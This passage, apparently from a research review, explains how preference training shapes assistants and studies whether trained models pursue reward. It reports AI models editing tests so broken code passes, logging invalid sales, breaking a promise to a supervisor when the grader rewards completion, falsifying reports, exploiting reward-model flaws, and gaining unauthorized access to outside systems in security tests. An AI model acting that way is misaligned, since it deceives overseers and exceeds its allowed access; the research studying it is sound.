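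The result is much closer in the noisy version, though, and small changes can reverse it. If raters valued the question at more than about 8.4, it would win the head-to-head vote. The choice of comparisons matters too. When noisy raters also compare both replies with the minority's answer, the question does better in that comparison than the majority's answer does (65% against 60%), and the two finish almost level overall. The bias against asking appears when one reading has a majority. If three readings were held by 40%, 30% and 30% of raters, the question would beat every answer outright, because most raters would regard any given answer as wrong. The table may also overrate questions, since raters usually judge a question before anyone has answered it and may value it at less than 8.

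Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain the result in general terms. They call information that affects people's judgments but does not reach the reward model *hidden context*. In the example, the hidden context is each rater's reading of the request, but it could also be the rater's income, the day of the week or the rater's instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a quantity from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another reply. For the three replies above, with consistent raters, it is 0.6 for the majority's answer, 0.5 for the question and 0.4 for the minority's answer.

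The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two replies and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, so real training only approximates a Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the result on a small artificial problem with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their own number, and the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. Every option was therefore worth its number on average, but the learned scores followed the Borda count. The Borda count gives 0.5 to an option worth 0.9 on average and 0.8 to one always worth 0.7.

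The Borda count uses a reply's position in each person's ranking and ignores how far apart the replies are in value, so for the 40% in the clarification example, −10 counts only as last place. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but a serious loss for those who need the money. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that weighing the strength of preferences could be dangerous, because it gives power to whoever has the most extreme ones. They also find that the two methods agree if hidden context affects every reply's value in the same random way, like noise. Bradley-Terry training then orders the replies by average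 value.

No method can always recover the averages from votes alone. If everyone in the clarification example valued the question at −5 instead of 8, consistent raters would still rank it between the right answer and the wrong one. The votes would not change, but the question would go from the best reply on average to the worst. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Inconsistency in the raters helps, because people choose more erratically when two replies are close in value, so their choices reveal something about how strong their preferences are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes noisy raters for this reason and obtains less pessimistic results than studies of consistent voters. It describes the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user" and measures the damage by dividing the best achievable average utility by the trained policy's average utility.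 For a policy that always gives the majority's answer in the original example, that ratio is $8/2=4$.

All of this applies only to hidden context. The reward model receives the conversation along with the reply, so if a student mentions her family's income and raters take it into account, the model can learn to score grant information highly for her. Preference training can therefore keep distinctions between users when they appear in the text. Gârbacea wants developers to supply more of this information, for example by adding a user's history to the conversation or splitting the reward into shared and personal parts. She cites gains of 15–30% for personalized models on the LaMP benchmark. But she also observes that the same person wants different things when exploring a topic and when making a critical decision, so a user profile can narrow down what a request means but not fully determine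 it.

### Learning first and acting afterwards

Learning what people want first and acting on it later would be open to objection even if developers could read raters' values directly. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues compare two designs. In *reward learning*, one module infers what the human wants and another acts on the result. In *assistance*, a single system does both, and it learns what the human wants in order to choose better actions.

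Shah explained the difference on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so an assistive robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. A reward learner has to finish estimating what she wants before it starts baking, so it can only wait or guess.

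The learning module may pass the acting module a full probability distribution over reward functions. By Russell's averaging argument, this helps less than one might expect, because the acting module can't learn anything further. Shah and his co-authors show that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance problem in which all communication comes before any other action. The best assistive policy can do at least as well because it can also mix communication with other actions.

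Shah describes two further advantages of a system that learns and plans at the same time. It can skip questions that aren't relevant to its task, such as how Alice wants her walls painted, and it can learn from her behaviour as it happens. If it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward learner would watch her bake an entire pie and help the next time.

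RLHF resembles reward learning, with raters in the first phase and users in the second. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes training on a fixed dataset from online RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons as training proceeds. This makes the learning more active, but developers still put the questions to raters rather than users.

However, Shah warns against confusing how people train a system with what the trained system does. He says that human feedback can train a system that acts like an assistive robot as well as one that acts like a reward learner. A chat assistant, for example, can reply with a clarifying question. A reward model can score that question, and the resulting policy can ask it, wait, and respond to the answer. The reward function no longer changes once the user arrives, but an assistance game has a fixed part too. His argument also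 concerns ideal systems. The paper addresses whether the optimal assistive policy is desirable but leaves open how to train one.

### Reward models that report uncertainty

Some researchers have tried to improve the reward model by having it estimate how uncertain each score is. They usually want to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy produces replies that the reward model scores too highly. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes methods that lower the reward for replies with uncertain scores or filter those replies out of training.

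Developers can estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. They can also use a Bayesian method that keeps a probability distribution over the weights in the network's last layer, which gives each score a variance. Distributional reward models are trained from the start to output a range of scores for each reply.

Training still needs one number for each reply, and Hahami and colleagues work out how to get it from a distribution of possible rewards. Their cautious version is

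$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which is at most the average reward and falls further below it as uncertainty grows. When $\beta$ is very large it equals the average, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the lowest reward considered possible. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6. The cautious score is 0.18 at $\beta=1$ and −0.84 at $\beta=0.1$, so with a small $\beta$ two dissenting models can nearly veto a reply.

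For a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$. Hahami and colleagues recommend this shortcut for small ensembles, where the finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. They show that it can be too pessimistic at low $\beta$. In the example with ten models and $\beta=0.1$, it gives a value below −2, although no model scored the reply lower than −1.

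An ensemble mostly measures uncertainty that comes from limited data. If ten reward models were each trained on unlimited votes that split 60/40, all ten would arrive at the same reward gap of 0.405, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty despite the raters' disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their distributional method for this case. It estimates how much a reply's value varies with hidden context, and that variation need not shrink with more data.

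The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not show which standard applied. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to get harmful replies from a model, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that ranked replies by a low estimate of their value did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement depended on using the low estimate, because the same distributional model preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time when it ranked replies by their average estimated value.

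Caution of this kind could also favour clarifying questions. In the earlier example, the question is worth 8 to everyone, while each answer is worth −10 to someone, so a cautious score based on the raters' true values would rate the question far higher. But comparisons do not generally contain those values. Whichever method developers choose, they reduce the distribution to a single reward before or during training. The finished policy does not receive the distribution, so a user's messages cannot narrow it.

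### A distribution over replies

Korbak and colleagues argue that penalized reinforcement learning is already a form of Bayesian inference. In the formula for the best policy, they treat the reference model as a prior distribution over texts and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as evidence about which texts are good. The trained policy is then the posterior, the result of updating the prior on that evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps. Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why models trained with the penalty keep producing varied and fluent text. They add that a full distribution over outputs lets people measure a model's uncertainty.

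The mathematics is sound, but the posterior is over replies, while the belief in an assistance game is over what the human wants. The two differ even when their probabilities match. For the request with two readings, if the clarifying question is left out and $\beta=1$, the trained policy gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, matching the proportions of users who want each. But it draws the answer at random, regardless of who is asking, so users get the right one only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time, for an average value of 0.4. Always giving the majority's answer would average 2. A machine that held the same 60/40 split as a belief about the user, and was able to ask, would ask and get 8.

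Hahami and colleagues extend the Bayesian reading to uncertain rewards and find that averaging over the uncertainty gives an effective reward of $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is higher for replies whose value is uncertain. In the clarification example with $\beta=0.1$, the majority's answer would receive 9.95 and the clarifying question 8, so the policy would favour the riskier answer, as it would for any $\beta$ below about 4. The cautious formula gives the majority's answer −9.9. Both formulas start from the same 60/40 uncertainty, but neither computes the expected value of 2 that an assistance game would use.

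The trained policy gets evidence about a particular user only through $x$, the conversation so far. If the assistant asks which reading is right and the user says "the second one", the formula applies to a longer $x$, with its own reference probabilities and scores, and the favoured reply can change completely. A network could produce this change by tracking both readings from the beginning, or by committing to one and switching when corrected. The training objective scores only the replies, so it does not distinguish between the two strategies.

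## Whether trained assistants pursue the learned reward

Training favours replies that score highly, whatever process inside the network produces them. Some researchers go further and conclude that a model trained this way is trying to get a high score. If they are right, assistants pursue a fixed objective, the reward itself, and a user's wishes matter only as far as they affect the score.

### From selection to pursuit

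The argument has four steps:

1. Training changes a model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.
2. After enough training, the model's outputs on the training tasks score about as highly as it can manage.
3. A model that scores this highly is a reward optimizer, meaning that it chooses outputs because it expects them to score highly.
4. It goes on choosing outputs that way after training, when users bring their own requests.

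Step 1 just describes the algorithm. Step 2 is roughly right, although training can only reinforce what a model tries, so it may never find the highest-scoring strategy. Step 3 does not follow, because it infers a purpose inside the model from an effect of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both policies earned the same reward in training.

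Language models raise the same problem. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks and scores it with automatic tests. The tests match the request exactly on 990 tasks but contain a mistake on the other ten. A model that faithfully carries out every request passes 990, while one that works out what will pass the tests passes all 1,000. A mostly faithful model that has learned a trick for faulty tests also passes all 1,000. Training pushes against complete faithfulness, but only through 1% of the tasks, and the scores don't favor the model that reasons about tests over the one with the trick.

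Step 4 needs separate support. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about how its work will be scored when it does programming tasks that resemble its training, but rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users when it is in an ordinary chat.

### Turner's objection and the replies

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejected step 3 in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these usually have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens the computations for recognizing rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later find out what the button does, but its training has given it no reason to press it. It even has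 a reason not to, since rewarding itself for pressing the button could train it to stop tidying up.

Turner also disputed the claim that selecting for reward must produce models that pursue it, since training selects equally for everything that coincides with reward. For example, if the goal in every training level is also the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet few people organize their lives around spreading their genes.

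He restricted the argument to algorithms that strengthen outputs according to their scores, including PPO, which developers have often used for RLHF. Critics correctly replied that some other systems are built to aim at reward, such as game-playing programs that search ahead for moves with the highest predicted value. But a chat assistant does not normally run such a search over its reward model before answering.

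A second reply is that a language model, unlike Turner's robot, already knows about reward when reinforcement learning begins, because it has read about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites. Early in training, it can produce the thought "the grader will probably check this", and if the output then scores well, training strengthens that thought along with the rest. Turner later accepted this and withdrew an argument that had relied on the learner's ignorance of reward. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

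The variety of training tasks is another reason to expect assistants to pursue the learned reward. Training reinforces working out what the grader will score highly on almost every task, whereas it reinforces a trick for mazes only on mazes. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a motivation as a pattern in the model that favours actions expected to lead to some result X. X can be as small as a closing bracket following an opening one in code. In their account, training selects a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to be selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the same reasoning to reward. Reward is a simple goal, and a model that pursues it needs no roundabout reasoning to do well in training. But the same assumptions also make a range of similar aims plausible.

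These replies show that a language model could become a reward optimizer, but only experiments can show whether training normally produces one.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Suppose an assistant is asked to fix a program and instead edits the test file so that the broken program passes. It may do this because it expects the edit to score well, because it learned a habit of editing test files from training tasks where this worked, or because it thought the user only wanted the tests to pass. The assistant might also have stable preferences about the state of the world, but these would hardly explain this shortcut.

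Expected score, the model's own preferences and a narrowly read task could each serve as a fixed objective. A habit is not an objective in the same sense, because the model does not choose the action for where it leads. The explanations differ in what ought to change the behaviour:

| What drives the choice | What should change it |
|---|---|
| Expected score | New information about what the grader rewards |
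| A habit that once scored well | A situation that looks less like training |
| Preferences of the model's own | Consequences that the model ranks higher or lower |
| The assigned task, read narrowly | New wording of the task, but not other signs of what the user would want |

### Models that follow the grader

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to optimize for reward. They first trained it on documents describing flaws in the reward models used for RLHF, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and tested it on others, which it also exploited. Separate habits cannot easily explain this, because training had never reinforced exploiting these other flaws. The model had apparently learned to produce whatever the documents described as highly rated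 by reward models.

That experiment shows that a language model can have such an objective and apply it to new cases. But the researchers gave the model that objective, so the experiment provides little evidence about what ordinary training produces.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined an actual training run. They use "grader" for any process that scores or monitors a model's outputs, and "reward-seeking" for the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They gave models false beliefs about the grader by training them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, then checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match. They chose this over the easier method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models may disbelieve such a statement or recognize a test.

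A single false belief turned out not to be enough. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law and adopted the style. A model that learns that the grader likes short loops could likewise conclude that users like them. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers style $f$ and the other party prefers the opposite, and in a second copy they swap. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the grader's pull is

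$$R(\text{grader prefers } f)-R(\text{other party prefers } f).$$

A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader.

They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three points of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence relative to users, leadership and the fictional law grew from early to late training. The difference in influence between any two of the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read about authorities.

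In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model received documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other received documents saying the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
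|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two late copies came from the same checkpoint but differed in what the documents had taught them about the grader and the leadership. A habit of breaking promises, or a narrow commitment to the task, would have produced similar rates in both. The difference in their rates is good evidence that the late checkpoint was largely a reward optimizer on this task. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

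The result conflicts with Turner's claim only if that claim is read broadly. Turner asked whether a model values the reward signal for its own sake, so that it would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pursues approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

It also complicates the comparison with Russell's two designs. The late checkpoint changed its behaviour in response to evidence about what someone wanted, much as the robot does in an assistance game, instead of following a fixed idea of which behaviour was best. But it was responding to the grader's preferences rather than the user's. A system like this could be uncertain about what its grader wanted, ask good questions and learn from the answers, and still fail the user whenever the user and the grader disagreed.

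This finding is limited evidence about the assistants people use. It comes from one training run of a 2025 model, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The documents described an automatic code grader, not a reward model trained on people's preferences. The run also left out the safety training that released assistants go through. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It identified the right party every time on short Python tasks. But on the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role least well of the three and had started from a base that already favoured the grader.

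Newer models also show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that a monitor of internal activity found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, pushing the network's internal states away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The second result indicates that the representation influenced the model's behaviour, though only during training.

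### Reward hacking and habits

Researchers studied how models exploit imperfect rewards well before they could test for reward-seeking. In early RLHF work, the main worry was over-optimization, where a model's score from the reward model keeps rising after people stop seeing improvement in its replies. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was also well documented. Since late 2024, attention has shifted to reasoning models, which developers train heavily on tasks that a program can check. Researchers usually call the problem reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

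*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models from several developers in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer-service model had to send each customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured whether it withheld the link more often from angry customers. All the leading models tested exploited at least some settings. Grok 4 did so the most, and two Claude models did so the least.

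They also compared four pairs of openly available models, in which the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning by its developers. The second model always hacked more, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This difference fits learned habits better than a general pursuit of score, as much of the training had consisted of mathematics and code. If the models had mainly learned to pursue score in general, the two figures should have been closer, because the scoring rules in the other settings were fairly plain. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to cheat.

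As an example of such a habit, Højmark and colleagues describe a model that marks difficult tests to be skipped without considering how its work is scored. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they state that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

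The two can still develop together. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader's pull on two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, the average pull on one point of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks this model had learned, so it had learned something broader than those hacks. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the pull rose only from 2 to 15 points.

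In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against hacking, "Never Game an Evaluation". They then gave it further reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking. For comparison, they trained the original model in the same environments. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of programming tasks that could only be passed by cheating. The models trained on the constitution also learned to hack on such tasks.

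On short writing tasks, however, the models with the constitution still hacked less than the original. In a typical task, the models were asked to write a thank-you note and told that the score would depend on the number of words like "grateful". This suggests that the reward had changed how the models behaved when programming, while part of their earlier training still shaped their behavior elsewhere. A model with one settled aim of scoring highly would be unlikely to hold back when told explicitly how to score.

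In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalized them for answering the same requests in plain form. Within 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% on the rewritten requests but barely rose on the plain ones. The models with the constitution had reached only 60% on the rewritten requests by then, but caught up later. In 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned in writing that the rules did not cover the case, compared with 34% for the original model. So a model could learn from reward to break a rule while still citing it and finding exceptions to it.

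### Preferences of the model's own

A model could also have a fixed objective that no grader ever rewarded. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They drew on a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each question in both orders. They then fitted the choices with a formula that gives each outcome $i$ an average utility $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$, which measures how much that utility fluctuates. The chance that the model picks outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

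$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right).$$

The standard normal cumulative distribution function, $\Phi$, turns the result into a probability. This model resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise.

A good fit means that one ranking accounts for most of a model's choices. Larger models had better fits and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

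Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems, and that larger models increasingly act on them. To test the second claim, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers also found that large models rank options similarly, and suspect this is because their pretraining data overlaps. If so, these preferences come mostly from the pretraining text rather than the reward.

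Critics objected that the preferences a model states in forced choices may not carry over to anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first reproduced the coherent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was tied to each text.

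The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could do better work when prompted differently. An instruction stressing the importance of good performance raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61.2%.

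Consequences did have some effect, however. When the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with unsponsored work. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers were likely to have trained models against, so this looks more like a learned response to harm than a preference the model weighs. They also cite a study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. The rankings may therefore guide some choices without working as incentives.

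Other studies find gaps between what models say and what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict the outcome of the last round of several games, where there is no later move to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes a measure of the gap between the principle a model states and the one its choices follow. The researchers could not make this comparison for Claude, one of the three models, because it was too neutral about its principles.

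Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a described person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If she would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, she should be indifferent between the first flight and the second plus $50. The models' answers broke such rules so badly that no single utility function could reproduce them. The answers were also less coherent than the choices that Mazeika and colleagues collected. An assistant has to make the same kind of judgment when it works out what a user wants. The results are not evidence about whether models have goals of their own, though, because the judgments were about someone else's preferences.

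Stable preferences alone would not make an assistant a fixed-objective design, since Russell's proposal also has a constant aim. The rankings would support the fixed-objective view only if they led the assistant to pursue particular outcomes despite evidence that the user wanted something else, and so far there is little evidence that they do.

### The assigned task as an objective

An assistant can also take its objective from the request. If it treats a request like "make the tests pass" as a complete statement of what the user wants, its objective changes with every user and every message. But during the task, the objective is as fixed as the vacuum robot's reward for cleaning up dirt, because further evidence of what the user would want can't change it.

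In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The company attributed this to the models pursuing the exercise recklessly and interpreting evidence about their surroundings in a biased way. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task.

That counts against explaining the incidents by a hidden goal of the models' own. Over-commitment to a task is harder to distinguish from habit, since a model trained on many exercises where persistence was rewarded would also tend to persist. The models could also have been pursuing a high score, because a model may expect someone to grade a test.

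Two of the settings used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide limited evidence on whether models pursue the learned reward. In one, models had to record sales on the last day of the quarter but could not reach their quota with valid sales, so some logged invalid ones. In the other, the file describing one of several tasks was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was supposed to summarize an article but found none, so it read the scoring program and made up a summary in the format the program would accept. Finishing the job and scoring well called for the same action in both settings, so these results don't show which goal the models were pursuing. But across the full suite of settings, models hacked substantially less when the researchers gave them a way to abandon the task or told them not to use a particular exploit.

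The models respected the limit more often once the researchers stated it and so made it part of the task. Part of the problem, therefore, was that the instructions had left it out. A user who has to state every limit has to write down a complete objective, which Russell considers hopeless. An assistant could avoid this by treating the request as evidence of what the user wants, but only if it can represent more than one thing she might have meant.

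## Whether models represent several readings of a request

An assistant might represent several meanings of a request and still reply as if there were only one. Its training gives a theoretical reason to expect such representations. Before developers train a model as an assistant, they train it to predict text by many writers, who often use the same words for different purposes. A model that kept track of those purposes would predict the text better.

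### Prediction as inference about the writer

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 rates "Polish" as the likeliest next word. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document has a hidden concept that shapes the whole text. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept it is dealing with. If $x$ is the text so far, $y$ a continuation and $z$ a concept, the best prediction is

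$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

This is a mixture of the continuations expected under each concept, weighted by how likely each concept is. The weight $p(z\mid x)$ is the concept's probability given the text so far, and it changes with every new word. In a request, the hidden concept includes what the writer wants. If the text leaves a 30% chance that "the old database" means a test copy, then replies about the test copy should receive about 30% of the probability.

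Xie and colleagues prove that a model will settle on the right concept as it sees more examples, provided the concepts are distinct enough. Their proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and the documents come from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each step. Their experiments also used synthetic data.

A Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not depend on the order of examples when the order carries no information, and they should not drift on average as it reads samples of its own output. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests for properties of this kind, and real models only partly pass, according to the review *Everything Is Prediction*. The Bayesian formula describes only what a model predicts, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether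 it represents a belief.

### Belief states inside networks

Researchers usually look for multiple readings with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activations. It is hard to distinguish a belief about what is going on from a prediction of the next word. Suppose a sequence repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. A reader who has just seen "01" knows that the random digit comes next. One who has just seen "10" cannot tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both readers think the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but they have different beliefs about where they are in the cycle, so they will predict later digits differently.

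Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small network on a more complicated sequence with 36 possible belief states, many of which implied the same next symbol. They recovered the beliefs from the activations by linear regression. Distances between states inside the network closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly matched distances between next-symbol predictions ($R^2=0.31$), so the network had kept distinctions it did not need to predict the next symbol.

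Something similar happens with text that looks natural. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) pushed a language model's activations in one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary prose, and changed the direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the prose alone. A probe on the new model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made was right 76.2% of the time.

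Neither hidden variable was a person's intention. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) comes closer by testing sentences that have two readings. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. In Pythia-70m, a very small language model, most of the active internal features supported one reading, but some supported the other at the same time. The model used these features to predict the next word but did not reuse them to answer follow-up questions about the sentence.

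### What a model infers about its user

The relevant hidden variable for an assistant is the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reports probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B with 94–98% accuracy. This looks like good evidence that the model forms a representation of its user.

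In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much the text alone reveals about the user. Simple classifiers trained on word and letter patterns in the same conversations, without a language model, did about as well. For age, both methods scored 98%. Other models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained clues to that attribute by design. Garg concludes that the published scores cannot establish that the model represents its user, though they do not show that it fails to.

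*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found weaker signals. Probes on Gemma and Llama models generally beat simple baselines in some of the later layers. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model, to state users' demographics outright, it mostly did no better than always guessing the largest group. Demographics are also a poor guide to what a user wants, since two people of the same age and education can ask for a database to be deleted and mean different ones.

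In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well models infer what a user wants. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and is then told which one the user chose. It has to infer the user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. Random guessing is right a third of the time.

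| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian calculation's guesses | 57% | 76% |

Most of the untrained models learned little from the user's choices, although Llama 3 70B improved by more than people did. These are older models, and stronger ones may do better. In the last two rows, Gemma learned more from the Bayesian calculation's guesses than from the correct answers, even though the guesses were often wrong in the early rounds. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because the guesses show what a reasonable assistant would recommend while it is still unsure.

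In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) probed the internals of the three versions of Gemma and found beliefs about the user's preferences in both trained versions but not in the original. Garg's objection is weaker here because all three versions received the same text, so any clues a probe could pick up from the wording alone should have appeared in the original too.

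The researchers then overwrote part of the belief with a different preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. The version trained on the Bayesian guesses scored 77% on this test. The version trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance, so its belief about the user had little effect on its recommendations. When the researchers extracted that version's belief from the network and used it to calculate the best flight, agreement with the ideal assistant rose by 9 percentage points. For the version trained on guesses, the same step added only 2 points.

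### Signs that a request is ambiguous

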